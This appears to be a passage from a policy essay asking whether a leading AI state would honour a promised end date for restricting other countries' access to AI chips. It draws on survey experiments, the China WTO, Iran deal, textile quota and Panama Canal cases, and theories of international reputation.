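Americans' attitudes to China also change. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations*, 34 percent of Americans favoured broad reductions in trade with China, down from 57 percent in 2021. A much smaller shift could reverse the result of the calculation above. If approval of restricting China's access to technology fell from 40 to 30 percent, and disapproval rose from 17 to 27 percent, V would drop to about 1 point. The successor who bore half the blame would then lose between 3 and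 4 points by breaking the promise, instead of gaining nearly 4.

Differences between age groups may help the beneficiary states a little. In the Pew survey, only 26 percent of adults under 30 thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, compared with 56 percent of those 65 and over. Today's younger adults will make up more of the electorate in 2036, though their opinions may change as they get older. However, AP-NORC's poll found that adults under 30 were more concerned than those over 60 about the speed of AI development. By the end date, the typical voter might care less about staying ahead of other countries but be more afraid of the AI that any country could build.

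## What happened to promised end dates in earlier agreements

Surveys can only suggest how people would react if a government broke a promised end date. Four earlier agreements included such dates, some of which have arrived, and give some idea of what leaders do when one does. They covered trade with China, Iran's nuclear programme, textile quotas and the Panama Canal.

### Keeping a restriction without an obvious breach

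A government that wants to keep a restriction past its end date seldom has to admit that it is breaking a promise. Its lawyers can read the text narrowly and conclude that the end-date clause covers less than people thought. If the restriction is to be relaxed only when a condition is met, officials can declare the condition unmet. They can also cite new information about the danger, or let the old measure lapse and adopt a similar one under another name.

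Suppose a leading state promised to end its licensing requirement for advanced AI chips on 1 December 2036. On 2 December, its officials could still require a licence for the networking equipment that links thousands of chips for training, on the grounds that the promise covered only chips. Or they could replace the chip licence with a "security certificate" that the same office takes just as long to issue. The president could then tell voters that the country had kept its word, and the beneficiary states would need a long, technical explanation to show that it had not.

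In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested whether new information excuses a president who backs down. As in Tomz's survey, a president threatened to use force against an invader and then did not. Some respondents also read that the president had received new information suggesting that the conflict was not in America's interests, and that military experts agreed. Levy and colleagues, who borrowed this wording for their own survey, report that 39 percent approved of the president who backed down with new information, compared with 33 percent for a president who never got involved. The 6-point difference could be due to chance, but the new information does seem to have removed the penalty for backing down. Levendusky and Horowitz also found that respondents' view of the president's competence was closely related to whether they punished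 the president.

The same excuse also nearly eliminated the penalty for breaking a promise to stay out of a war, though the margin of error ranged from a 9-point loss to a 6-point gain.

Excuses may work less well in practice than in the survey by Levy and colleagues, who told respondents as fact that the president had new information and that the experts agreed. A real president would face opponents who called the information old and the experts hand-picked. But a narrow reading of the text or a replacement measure, which neither survey tested, could work better than new information does. A president who relies on a narrow reading can deny having changed course, rather than admit it by citing new information, and most voters will not check the text.

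### Who has to act on the end date

These methods are harder to use when a restriction expires automatically, because the government has to issue a new rule to keep it. If ending the restriction requires a new decision, anyone who can block that decision is an obstacle for the beneficiary state.

Suppose any new measure needs approval from the security ministry, the trade ministry and the legislature, and each has an independent 70 percent chance of approving a given proposal. The chance that all three approve is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. A restriction that expires automatically therefore has a 34 percent chance of surviving, because all three must approve an extension. If all three must instead approve ending the restriction, it has a 66 percent chance of surviving.

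Automatic expiry protects the beneficiary less when all three bodies want to keep the restriction. If each had a 90 percent chance of approving an extension and a 30 percent chance of approving an end, the restriction would survive automatic expiry 73 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent if all three had to approve ending it. And if a single licensing office can write a new rule by itself, it may be able to replace an expired restriction in an afternoon.

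### China's fifteen-year clause at the WTO

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 11 December 2001, on terms that let other members treat its exports more strictly than most countries' exports. One of those terms had a fifteen-year limit. China's case is the closest of the four to a tiered AI restriction, because the countries that had to lift the restriction on China also benefited from it.

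The restriction concerned dumping, which means exporting a product for less than its normal value, usually its price at home. An importing country can charge a duty to cover the difference. The United States and the European Union thought the state influenced Chinese prices too much for them to be reliable, so they estimated normal value from prices or costs in another country. *China's Market Economy Status Under WTO Antidumping Law After 2016* (Rao 2013) describes a US Commerce Department investigation of colour televisions from China and Malaysia in 2003 and 2004. The sets were essentially identical and used the same internationally available parts. The department found no dumping by the Malaysian producers. For the Chinese producers, it used India as a stand-in and found dumping margins of up to 78 percent. At that margin, a set exported for $100 would have a normal value of $178.

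According to Rao, the United States told China that there would be no agreement on membership without this method, and China accepted it but asked for a time limit. Rao, then a law student in Beijing, relied here on a report by China's commerce ministry, so this is China's account. The deal closely resembles the sunset bargain in the AI case, in which a state accepts a restriction it dislikes because the restriction has an end date.

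Paragraph 15(a) of China's accession terms began by allowing importing countries to use either Chinese prices or a method not strictly based on them. Subparagraph (i) required them to use Chinese prices for producers who could clearly show that market conditions prevailed in their industry, while subparagraph (ii) allowed another method for producers who could not. A later sentence provided that subparagraph (ii) "shall expire 15 years after the date of accession". The negotiators left room for argument because they did not specify what would then happen to producers who still could not show market conditions.

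China argued that the right to ignore Chinese prices came from subparagraph (ii) and ended with it. The WTO's highest tribunal, the Appellate Body, gave this reading some support in a 2011 dispute over steel fasteners. It largely accepted China's description of the special rules as temporary and wrote as if all of paragraph 15(a) would end in 2016, though it was not deciding that question. An earlier US government statement also helped China's case. Telep and Lutz, in *China's Long Road to Market Economy Status*, quote a 2002 report in which American trade officials told Congress that the method was "available for fifteen years". The government later said this meant at least fifteen years.

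The United States argued that only subparagraph (ii) had expired. The opening words of paragraph 15(a) remained, and they mentioned a method not based on Chinese prices. On this reading, the expiry might have shifted the burden of proof to importing countries, which would now have to show that market conditions were missing, but it had not abolished the method. Rao wrote his article to rebut a similar argument that the trade lawyer Bernard O'Connor had made years earlier.

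The United States also argued that it had never needed paragraph 15. In *European Union* (2017), the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) told the WTO that the general rules on dumping had always required market prices, and cited the terms on which Poland, Romania and Hungary had joined the trading system decades earlier. Rao had already argued that the note in those rules about state-run economies applies only where the state has a near-total monopoly of trade and fixes all domestic prices, which would be very hard to show for China.

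USTR added that members had never agreed on a date after which China would automatically count as a market economy. It said they had expected China to become one within fifteen years, and that China had not. USTR was in effect treating the end date as a condition, and the American government judged whether China met it. Telep and Lutz list the six factors in the US legal test for a market economy, which include the convertibility of the currency and the state's control over prices. The sixth is "such other factors as the administering authority considers appropriate".

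When the clause expired on 11 December 2016, little changed. Japan had announced two days earlier that it would not recognise China as a market economy unless China changed its policies. China's foreign ministry told Japan to honour its commitment instead of "beating around the bush", according to China Daily's *China urges Japan to abide by WTO anti-dumping agreement* (2016). The German broadcaster DW reported that the EU's trade commissioner, Cecilia Malmström, said the EU was not declaring China a market economy but was making its system "country-neutral". In its press release *China WTO Market Economy Status: What changes after 11 December? Nothing* (2016), the European industry alliance AEGIS Europe took the view that the expiry changed nothing.

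In October 2017, the US Commerce Department applied its six factors again and concluded that China was still not a market economy. The EU replaced its old method with one that applied in principle to every country and let investigators disregard prices where they found significant distortions. That December, the European Commission published its first report on such distortions, about China. Between them, American and European officials had read the clause narrowly, declared a condition unmet, produced new findings and replaced one measure with another.

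China filed WTO complaints against the United States and the EU the day after the clause expired, but pursued only the one against the EU. In June 2019, the WTO suspended that case at China's request and over the EU's objections. In *Beijing does not wish to conclude its dispute against previous EU anti-dumping methodology*, Donceel reported talk in Geneva that the panel's confidential interim report largely favoured the EU. China did not revive the case within the twelve months allowed, so the panel's authority lapsed. The complaint against the United States was still at the consultation stage in January 2019, according to USCC (2019), a commission that advises Congress on China.

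China might have struggled to win even with a better text. King & Spalding, the law firm where Telep and Lutz worked, suggested that the complaints could be premature if American and European law allowed but did not require officials to ignore Chinese prices. China might then have had to wait and challenge individual decisions. Telep and Lutz added that the United States could have ignored an unfavourable ruling, leaving China to negotiate or retaliate.

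Whether the importing countries broke a promise is therefore still in dispute, and if Donceel's report is right, the panel may have thought the EU had not. But China had expected its exporters to be treated differently after fifteen years, and in practice they were not.

There is no sign that any leader lost support at home over this. The end date fell a month after an American presidential election, as the December 2036 date in the earlier example would. Barack Obama was about to leave office, and Donald Trump had won after promising to be tougher on Chinese trade. Japan had changed prime minister seven times since 2001. In Europe, the political pressure was to keep the restriction. The European Parliament voted 546 to 28 for its *Resolution on China's market economy status* (2016), which stressed that China was not a market economy. One study estimated that ending the restriction would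 put 1.7 to 3.5 million European jobs at risk. A politician who argued for keeping the promise would have had to justify putting it ahead of steelworkers' jobs.

### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 and lifted its own sanctions in January 2016. Its power to restore them under the deal was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

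This power, known as snapback, had an unusual design. Any party to the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The old sanctions would return thirty days later unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a single one could bring back the sanctions even if the rest of the Council objected.

The United States had abandoned its side of the bargain long before the end date. Obama had not submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, and in March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Trump campaigned against the deal, withdrew from it in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although UN nuclear inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits.

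Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the limits in stages. The deal allowed it to enrich uranium until at most 3.67 percent was the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. By 2021, Iran was enriching to 60 percent, which is technically close to weapons grade, and had restricted inspections. The inspectors estimated that it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent by June 2025. That month, their agency's board found Iran in breach of its separate obligations on nuclear safeguards, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

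Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. They offered to support a delay of up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. In September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted and a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay their return each won only four of the Council's fifteen votes. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, three weeks before the power to restore them would have lapsed. Iran, Russia and China rejected this as unlawful, arguing that the Europeans had not met their own obligations under the deal.

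Powerful states did not simply ignore the end date in the Iran nuclear deal, since the text allowed snapback and Iran's breaches were large and well documented. But those breaches began after the United States had withdrawn, and Iran described them as a response. A beneficiary state under an AI agreement could face a similar problem. If the leading state failed to deliver, its natural response would be to start building data centres, which the leading state could then cite as a reason to keep its restrictions.

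Resolution 2231 also set earlier end dates, which are a small test of automatic expiry. A UN arms embargo on Iran was due to end in October 2020. The Trump administration wanted to extend it, but that required a new resolution, and only one other Council member voted for the American draft. The embargo expired on time. UN restrictions on Iran's missile programme also expired on schedule, in October 2023, but Britain and the EU kept similar restrictions under their own laws, citing Iran's breaches. Automatic expiry ended the UN measure both times, but individual governments could still impose their own.

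The American withdrawal was the clearest breach in this case, and voters knew about it. In a CNN poll that May, 63 percent of Americans thought the country should stay in the deal. Trump's approval in Gallup's weekly polls still stayed slightly above 40 percent through the month. Other news could have offset a small loss of support over the withdrawal, but a penalty of 12 or 16 points would have been hard to miss. Trump had also not made the promise himself, and his own voters had heard him call the deal terrible for years.

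### The end of textile quotas

For decades, rich countries limited imports of textiles and clothing from poorer ones, with separate quotas for each product and country. In the 1994 agreements that created the WTO, they promised to end these quotas within ten years. Importing countries had to exempt products from quotas in four stages, measured by share of their 1990 import volume: 16 percent at the start of 1995, 17 percent in 1998, 18 percent in 2002 and the remaining 49 percent on 1 January 2005.

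The importers could choose which products to free first, and they mostly chose ones they had not been restricting. This left nearly all the painful changes for the last day. In the United States, George W. Bush's government had to carry out those changes, although Bill Clinton's had promised them. A suspicious exporter could easily have concluded that the importers were preparing to break their promise.

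In 2004, textile associations from the United States, Turkey, Mexico and elsewhere asked governments to keep the quotas until the end of 2007. Some small exporting countries sympathised, because their quotas had guaranteed them sales they expected to lose to China. But the quotas ended on time. The negotiators had written into the agreement that "there shall be no extension", and governments could have got around this only with the consent of other WTO members, including large exporters such as India and China, which had no reason to give it.

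China's relief was short-lived. American imports of Chinese cotton trousers in the first months of 2005 were more than ten times those of a year earlier. China's terms of WTO entry allowed other members to cap the growth of its textile exports, generally at 7.5 percent a year, if those exports disrupted their markets. The United States introduced the first new caps in May, and in November the two governments agreed on broader limits lasting until the end of 2008. The EU had negotiated limits until the end of 2007.

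European retailers had already ordered their autumn stock when the EU limits took effect, and about 80 million garments piled up at ports and in warehouses that summer. Newspapers called it the "bra wars". The shortage of sweaters and underwear made the front pages, which an overdue clause in a trade agreement probably would not have done. In September the EU and China reached a compromise that released the goods.

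Importers kept their promise to exporters in India and Bangladesh on the agreed date. China had to wait three or four more years for some products. This delay did not break the promise, because China had agreed in writing to a safeguard allowing it when it joined the WTO. The later limits also ended on schedule.

### The Panama Canal

The United States controlled the Panama Canal and a strip of land on either side of it for most of the twentieth century. In September 1977, President Jimmy Carter and Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, signed two treaties under which Panama would take over the canal at noon on 31 December 1999. The United States kept a permanent right to defend the canal's neutrality. The Senate approved each treaty by 68 votes to 32, one more than it needed.

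The promise to hand over the Panama Canal had to last 22 years, through three changes of president. In most 1977 polls, more Americans opposed the treaties than supported them. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against giving up the canal in 1976 and opposed ratification. Several senators who voted for the treaties lost their seats in 1978 and 1980, after opponents used the vote against them.

Reagan won the presidency in 1980 and kept the treaties anyway. His successor, George H. W. Bush, sent more than 20,000 troops into Panama in December 1989 to remove its ruler, Manuel Noriega. American soldiers controlled the capital, which gave Bush a better opportunity than most presidents to keep the canal. Instead, he listed protecting the canal treaty among his reasons for the invasion, and in 1990 a Panamanian became the canal's administrator, as the treaty required.

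Panama took over the canal on the promised day in 1999. By then, few Americans were still paying attention. Some Republicans worried about a Hong Kong company running ports at both ends of the canal, but they did not seriously try to stop the handover. Clinton stayed away from the ceremony, and Carter led the American delegation.

Panama had more leverage than its size suggests. More than twenty people died in riots over the American presence in January 1964. Carter warned during the ratification debate that defending the canal against a hostile population might take 100,000 troops. Anyone with explosives could have closed the canal, and it was useful to the United States only if it stayed open. The United States was also giving up less than it once would have, because its largest aircraft carriers and many oil tankers were by then too big for the locks.

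The handover was gradual, too. The American-run Canal Zone ceased to exist in 1979, and Panamanians steadily took over the jobs. By the end date, an American president who wanted to keep the canal would have had to take it away from the people already running it. The textile importers, by contrast, left the hardest step until last. An AI agreement could follow the canal example by raising the limits on foreign chip purchases every year, leaving only the last increase for the end date.

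A promise can come back into dispute even after a government has kept it. In his January 2025 inaugural address, Trump said of the Panama Canal, "we're taking it back".

### Why governments kept some promises

| Agreement | Years to the end date | Changes of leader | Public attention at the end date | Outcome | Domestic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's WTO clause | 15 | One in the United States, seven in Japan | High in industry, low elsewhere | Clause expired, similar treatment continued | None visible |
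| Iran nuclear deal | 10 | Three in the United States, five in Britain | High | Sanctions returned three weeks before the end date | None visible |
| Textile quotas | 10 | One in the United States | Moderate, then high over the Chinese limits | Quotas ended on time, with temporary limits on China | None visible |
| Panama Canal | 22 | Three in the United States | Low | Handed over on time | Fell on senators who supported the promise |

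Audience costs do not explain very convincingly why governments kept these two promises. By 1981, politicians had seen colleagues lose their seats for supporting the Panama treaties. Reagan's voters would probably have forgiven him for repudiating an agreement he had always opposed. In the textile case, the organised pressure on American politicians came from mills and their workers, who wanted the quotas to stay. No large group of voters was ready to punish a president for keeping quotas on Indian shirts.

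Fear of punishment may still have played a part. These cases don't rule out that Reagan worried about looking unreliable once he was responsible for the country's word. But as Snyder and Borghard argued about threats, some punishment should be visible when leaders do break their word. The American withdrawal from the Iran deal was a clear and well-known breach, and it had no obvious effect on the president's popularity. The China clause is a weaker test because trade lawyers disagreed about whether it had been breached, so voters were unlikely to punish anyone for it.

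Law explains more of the outcomes, but only when the text is clear. All four agreements had some force in international law and set end dates precise to the day. The textile agreement prohibited extensions, and the Panama treaty specified an hour. China's terms did not make clear what would change on the end date. The form of the commitment also mattered in Washington. Reagan inherited treaties that the Senate had approved, while Trump inherited a deal that Obama had made on his own authority and that Trump could leave the same way.

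Reciprocity probably helped the textile exporters. In the same package of agreements, developing countries had accepted new rules on patents and trade in services, which rich countries wanted to keep. WTO members could also sue, and India, Pakistan and Costa Rica had each won cases against American textile restrictions before the quotas ended. If the United States had kept the quotas, it would have faced more cases and would have found it harder to ask the same countries for further concessions in the trade talks then under way.

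The beneficiary's leverage only partly explains whether end dates were kept. It explains Panama's case well. But China, which was far more powerful in 2016 than Panama had been in 1977 and could have retaliated against American and European exporters, did not get the treatment it expected. Iran's leverage was its nuclear programme, and using it gave the Europeans their legal grounds for snapback. A beneficiary state needs a way to penalise delay that does not also give the leading state a reason to delay.

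The value of the restriction to the states that had to lift it may matter more. American retailers and shoppers gained from the end of textile quotas, and ships could use the canal whoever ran it. The dumping rules protected industries that employed many voters, and the Iran sanctions concerned a possible nuclear weapon. The gain from delay, G, was fairly small in the first two cases and large in the other two. A leading state's advantage in frontier AI would probably be worth at least as much to it as its dumping rules, although chipmakers might press for an end to the restriction, as retailers did with the textile quotas.

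In both disappointing cases, the stronger states could also argue that the beneficiary had not done its part. They complained that China had not become a market economy and that Iran had enriched far too much uranium. The textile exporters and Panama had much less left to prove by the end date. A state that accepts an AI restriction should therefore want good evidence of its own compliance. Regular inspections of its data centres would be intrusive, but without them the leading state could claim in the tenth year to suspect secret training runs, and the beneficiary might be unable to disprove this.

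These four cases don't show how often governments keep promised end dates. They are well-known agreements chosen for their contrasts, and many others never became famous because they expired as promised. Counting two of the four as kept also depends on how one classifies a disputed clause and a deal that both sides had breached. Even if the four had been drawn at random and governments had plainly kept two, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7 to 93 percent. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to list every agreement with an end date from a source such as the UN's treaty collection, and decide what counts as a breach before looking up what happened.

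## Whether international reputation can take the place of domestic punishment

Foreign governments might enforce an end date even if voters won't. The twenty states in the hypothetical bargain gave up ten years of AI development for the promise, so their officials will remember it even if the news doesn't cover it. These officials have no reason to go without chips to calm the leading state's voters, however frightened of AI those voters are. They can also refuse new trade deals or military bases to whoever is in office, including a successor who campaigned against the agreement. In the earlier condition for keeping the promise, F, the damage to reputation abroad, is no smaller when few voters notice the breach or when most of them like the restriction.

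Governments also watch how a state treats other countries. Before dismantling Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, Muammar Gaddafi repeatedly sought assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him. In 2011, under a different president, the United States joined a military intervention against him. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), call this arguably a broken assurance. North Korea's government publicly cited Libya as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons, though it had other reasons too. Eight years after an American promise to Libya, a third country held a new president's actions against the United States.

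Finke expected great powers to comply with an AI agreement mainly to protect their reputations. But he thought reputation would be especially valuable if states with advanced AI still gained from trading with states that lack it, and he was unsure whether they would.

### What foreigners conclude from a broken commitment

In May 2024, a researcher asked 1,515 American adults to read about tension between China and Japan in the 2030s. Half read that China had announced a massive military build-up, and half read that Japan had. Some people in each half also read that the build-up broke an earlier commitment, either China's to a peaceful rise or Japan's to military restraint. The build-up was the same for everyone within each half, so any difference in their answers had to come from news of the broken commitment.

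That news cut the share of respondents who would believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points. The drop for Japan was 5 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. A finer four-point scale showed a small loss of credibility for Japan, from 3.07 to 2.91, but China's loss was more than twice as large.

The researcher also asked whether respondents were willing to work with the Chinese or Japanese government, and their willingness did not reliably fall for either country. Respondents could apparently stop believing a government and still want to work with it. A leading state that breaks its promise might therefore lose few partners despite many complaints about its credibility.

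Cebul and his co-authors had run a related experiment in March 2018 with 1,028 Americans. In their story, set in 2025, China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers, and promised peaceful relations in return. Respondents also read that China had made a deal with Vietnam over other islands in 2020, and had since either kept to it or pressed Vietnam for more. The researchers separately varied whether China or the United States had the stronger forces in the region.

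Respondents rated China's promise about 0.34 points more credible on a five-point scale if China had kept its word to Vietnam, and they were about 13 percent less willing to resist its demand. The effect on credibility is somewhat smaller than the 0.40 points that China lost on a four-point scale in the 2024 survey, although the earlier experiment should have made the effect of reputation easier to detect because it described a specific deal and a crisis involving the respondents' own country. In the scenario where China broke its word, it had also behaved more aggressively, so part of the effect may have come from the aggression.

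In both surveys, ordinary Americans answered questions about other countries, whereas a beneficiary state needs to know how foreign officials would judge the leading state. But the surveys support the basic claim that outsiders hold a broken commitment against a state, even when it was made to someone else.

### Why allies may punish the least

The difference between China and Japan suggests that a leading state's allies may be the least inclined to punish it. People tend to blame a rival's bad behaviour on its character and a friend's on its circumstances. A Japanese build-up might also make Americans safer, which would give them little reason to resent the broken promise. If the United States kept chips from twenty countries past the end date, an ally that already had all the chips it wanted might see the delay as prudent.

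This would be a problem for the beneficiary states, because allies have the most cooperation to withhold. A rival may quickly conclude that the leading state cannot be trusted, but it probably believed that already, and it has fewer joint projects to cancel.

However, this may not hold for an ally that is itself waiting for chips. In 1966, France pulled out of an agreement on the status of NATO forces. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations* (2023), found that the other members reacted angrily and tried to punish France, even though they had known what it intended. They were France's allies, but they were also parties to the agreement it abandoned. A beneficiary state that is an ally would be in much the same position.

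### How much cooperation governments withdraw

Schmidt also measured what governments do after another state leaves a treaty. He studied 222 cases between 1945 and 2010 in which one state was the first to leave a multilateral treaty registered with the United Nations and the others stayed. For each, he compared how often the remaining members ratified other agreements with the departing state before and after it left, and he made the same comparison for states outside the treaty.

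After a state withdrew from a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with it over the next seven years. States outside the treaty did not react measurably, although withdrawals are public and they could have drawn the same conclusion about the state's reliability. Schmidt attributes this difference to states learning mainly from what happens to them.

Leaving a treaty is usually legal, so these figures do not directly measure the penalty for a breach. A government that stays in an agreement and ignores its end date may cause more resentment than one that leaves openly, or less if its lawyers can argue that it has complied. But the 7.9 percent figure gives some idea of scale. In the earlier example, with the restriction popular and a successor in office, penalties from foreign governments and elites had to exceed 6.6 points even after a publicity campaign. If elites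 did nothing and the leading state lost 7.9 percent of the value of its new agreements with the beneficiary states, those agreements would have to be worth about 84 points in total for the loss to reach 6.6, compared with a gain from delay of only 5 points.

Some of Schmidt's other results are more encouraging for beneficiary states. The members reacted more strongly when a withdrawal attracted more public attention. Publicity about a broken end date could therefore increase the reputational damage abroad, even where breaking the date pleases voters at home. The damage also spread to unrelated subjects when the treaty concerned security or economics, and an agreement on AI chips concerns both.

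The results also favour one treaty over twenty separate deals, because a single treaty makes all twenty beneficiaries members. If the leading state instead signs with each beneficiary separately and breaks its promise to Chile, the other nineteen are outsiders, and outsiders in Schmidt's data did nothing.

### When a breach changes what others believe

Guzman (2006) argues in *Reputation and International Law* that states guard their reputations because other governments make bigger concessions to a state whose promises they believe, so a good reputation helps in every later negotiation. In his model, observers expect a state with a good reputation to keep its word even when doing so is fairly burdensome, and a state with a bad reputation to break its word under a lighter burden. They revise their opinion of a state only if it does something they did not expect.

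In Guzman's model, a breach that everybody expected therefore does no harm to a state's reputation, which is a serious problem if breaking the promise could secure a lead in frontier AI. Suppose foreign governments think there is a 70 percent chance that the leading state is reliable. If the gain from breaking the promise is modest, a reliable state might break it 5 percent of the time and an unreliable one 60 percent. A breach would then lower their estimate from 70 percent to about 16 percent. If the gain is so large that a reliable state would break the promise 80 percent of the time and an unreliable one 95 percent, the same breach would lower the estimate only to about 66 percent. Foreign governments would learn very little from it, because almost any state would have done the same.

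The beneficiary states would not have signed if they had thought a breach this likely. But the damage to reputation depends on what governments expect when the end date arrives, and ten years of AI progress or an election could change those expectations. When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, Australia's prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, expressed regret but noted that Trump had long promised to do it. Inside Climate News' *Climate Cooperation Will Suffer as the U.S. Disengages From International Commitments* reports that Germany's environment minister called the American exit from the UN climate framework expected but disappointing. If a presidential candidate promises throughout the campaign to keep the chip restriction, other governments may mostly expect the breach before the new president takes office.

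France's allies were angry in 1966 even though they were not surprised, so Guzman's model is probably incomplete. Governments may punish a state because they feel wronged, not only because they have learned something about it.

### Whether one broken promise taints the others

How much a state loses also depends on how many of its other promises come into doubt. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argued that a state has several reputations, contrary to the common view that it has a single one which any breach will damage. They pointed out that the United States paid its NATO bills while falling behind on its UN dues. Officials at each organisation responded to how the United States treated their organisation and cared little about its general record.

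In Downs and Jones's theory, a breach makes other governments doubt only those promises that could become burdensome for the same reasons as the broken one and that the state values no more highly. When security forces in Haiti turned away American troops on a UN mission, a US policymaker complained of a blow to American credibility. Downs and Jones replied that German officials would never have thought to worry about whether the United States would protect them, because they knew it valued Germany far more than Haiti.

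Reputation protects small states poorly under a tiered AI restriction. The leading state can keep chips from Kenya while supplying Japan, and Japan will conclude that it matters more to the leading state than Kenya does. Other small states will take Kenya's treatment as a warning, but they have little to withhold in response. Downs and Jones found it disconcerting that reputation gives the most protection to the states that need it least.

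A common ceiling on training runs is different because the leading state cannot keep the ceiling for Kenya and lift it for Japan. A breach harms every signatory, including those whose cooperation the leading state values most.

Guzman argued that states are more likely to keep some promises if they have a separate reputation in each area. If a state's reputation in trade depends only on its conduct in trade, each trade dispute matters more, because good behaviour elsewhere cannot make up for a broken trade promise. If reputation in AI worked the same way, a leading AI state that expected to need many more AI agreements would have a strong reason to honour the end date. But Guzman conceded that other interests override international law more often in national security than in trade, and governments increasingly treat frontier AI as a security matter.

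The evidence supports parts of both positions. Americans in the experiment by Cebul and colleagues judged a promise to the United States by how China had treated Vietnam, a much weaker country. This does not fit the idea that powerful states can ignore what happens to small ones. But both disputes were about islands, so respondents may not have applied the lesson to trade or climate. They were also told about the Vietnamese case, while the outsiders in Schmidt's data had to notice for themselves and apparently did not.

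### Whether the state or the government pays

Guzman treated the state as if it were one long-lived person. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, objected that governments make the decision, and governments do not last as long as states. Suppose the leading state would gain 20 units once by delaying the promised end date, but would then lose 3 units a year for twenty years, or 60 in total. A state that counted the whole loss would keep its promise. A president with four years left would count only 12 units of the loss and break the promise, while one sure of eight years would count 24 and keep it. Concern for the party's future might lengthen a president's horizon a little, but parties also focus on upcoming elections.

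The size of the loss also depends on whom foreigners blame. Brewster illustrated this with the American detention of terrorism suspects at Guantanamo Bay. If foreigners blamed the Bush administration's views, a new president with different views could repair the damage fairly easily. If they blamed American voters for supporting such policies, repair would take several elections. If they blamed a constitution that gives presidents great freedom in wartime, repair might take constitutional change or a long record of better behaviour.

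International reputation doesn't help a beneficiary state very much. If foreigners blame only the government, as in the leader-specific punishment described earlier, the penalty may end at the next election. If they blame the state itself, one president's actions will hardly change their opinion of it, so that president has little reason to worry about it. Brewster thought this kind of reputation was more likely to indicate whether a state would comply than to make it comply.

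Brewster also questioned the usual threat of excluding a promise-breaker from future agreements. In a later book, Guzman argued that this threat should work well in large treaties, because every injured state can lower its opinion of the offender without harming itself. Brewster replied that excluding a state defeats the purpose when the problem needs everyone's participation. Other governments would not keep a heavy polluter out of the next climate treaty to punish it for violating the last one. For the same reason, the beneficiary states could hardly refuse to sign another AI safety agreement with the state that has the most powerful AI. They would have to withhold something else, such as trade or military cooperation.

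Brewster also objected that nobody can say in advance how large a reputation cost will be. In 2002, the Bush administration raised steel tariffs in violation of WTO law. On Guzman's theory, this might have hurt American credibility on every subject for years, or only on trade in a few politically sensitive goods. A negotiator for a beneficiary state faces the same uncertainty, and should be wary of accepting ten years of restraint on the basis of a penalty that could be close to zero.

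### If AI makes the leading state much stronger

Even a penalty that would deter the leading state today may not deter it on the end date. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. States usually hold an offender to account by treating it worse in later dealings, which assumes that it will still need something from them. A state with a large enough lead in AI might care much less about how others treat it.

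The leading state's gains from keeping its promise and from breaking it could both change over time. Suppose that at signing, it values the beneficiary states' cooperation at 8 units and delaying the end date at 5, so it would keep its promise. Over ten years, its AI systems learn to do much of the work it used to buy abroad, and the value of that cooperation falls to 4. Meanwhile, its lead becomes more valuable, and the value of delay rises to 12. The leading state would then break the promise even if every foreign government remembered it.

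In an experiment by Cebul and colleagues, respondents had less faith in China's promise when China had the stronger forces, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. But a good record helped a strong China about as much as a weak one, and it more than made up for the trust lost through military superiority. This suggests that a state has more need of a good record as it becomes more powerful, if it still wants others to cooperate willingly. China's superiority in the experiment was only regional, though, and a huge lead in AI might frighten people more than a good record could reassure them.

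Patell and Guest thought that a ruined reputation would probably do the United States at least some harm, however powerful it became. The country would probably rather prosper among willing partners than rule over resentful ones. But they doubted that this alone would make a promise credible.

AI might let the United States threaten the survival of any rival, but that is an extreme case, and such an advantage may not be possible. Keeping chips from twenty countries for two more years would bring a much smaller gain, so a much smaller penalty might prevent it. The lead might also be temporary. A government that expects other countries to catch up in five years has to consider how they will treat it then.

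A breach could also harm a powerful state in ways other than excluding it from future treaties. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, an article in the *Washington University Global Studies Law Review*, proposes that violations of international law can lead other states to see the violator as a security threat. If the leading state kept the restriction past its end date, other governments might decide that it meant to dominate them. They could respond by spending more on their armed forces or pooling their AI research, which would hurt the leading state even if it never wanted to sign another treaty. But the leading state might take this response as proof that it had been right to keep its lead.

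### What the beneficiary states can withhold

The beneficiary states may also be able to impose costs directly. Downs and Jones called these costs linkage penalties and distinguished them from a loss of reputation. A government that cuts off mineral exports because its chips have not arrived is trying to force a change of policy, while one that lowers its opinion of a promise-breaker is protecting itself from the next broken promise. Downs and Jones expected linkage penalties to work less well against large and powerful states.

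AI supply chains could give some fairly small countries unusual power, though. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory they use. If the twenty beneficiary states included even one such country, the leading state would have to take seriously a threat to delay shipments. But countries this important to the AI industry would probably have negotiated a place in the upper tier at the start. The lower tier is more likely to contain states the leading state thinks it can do without.

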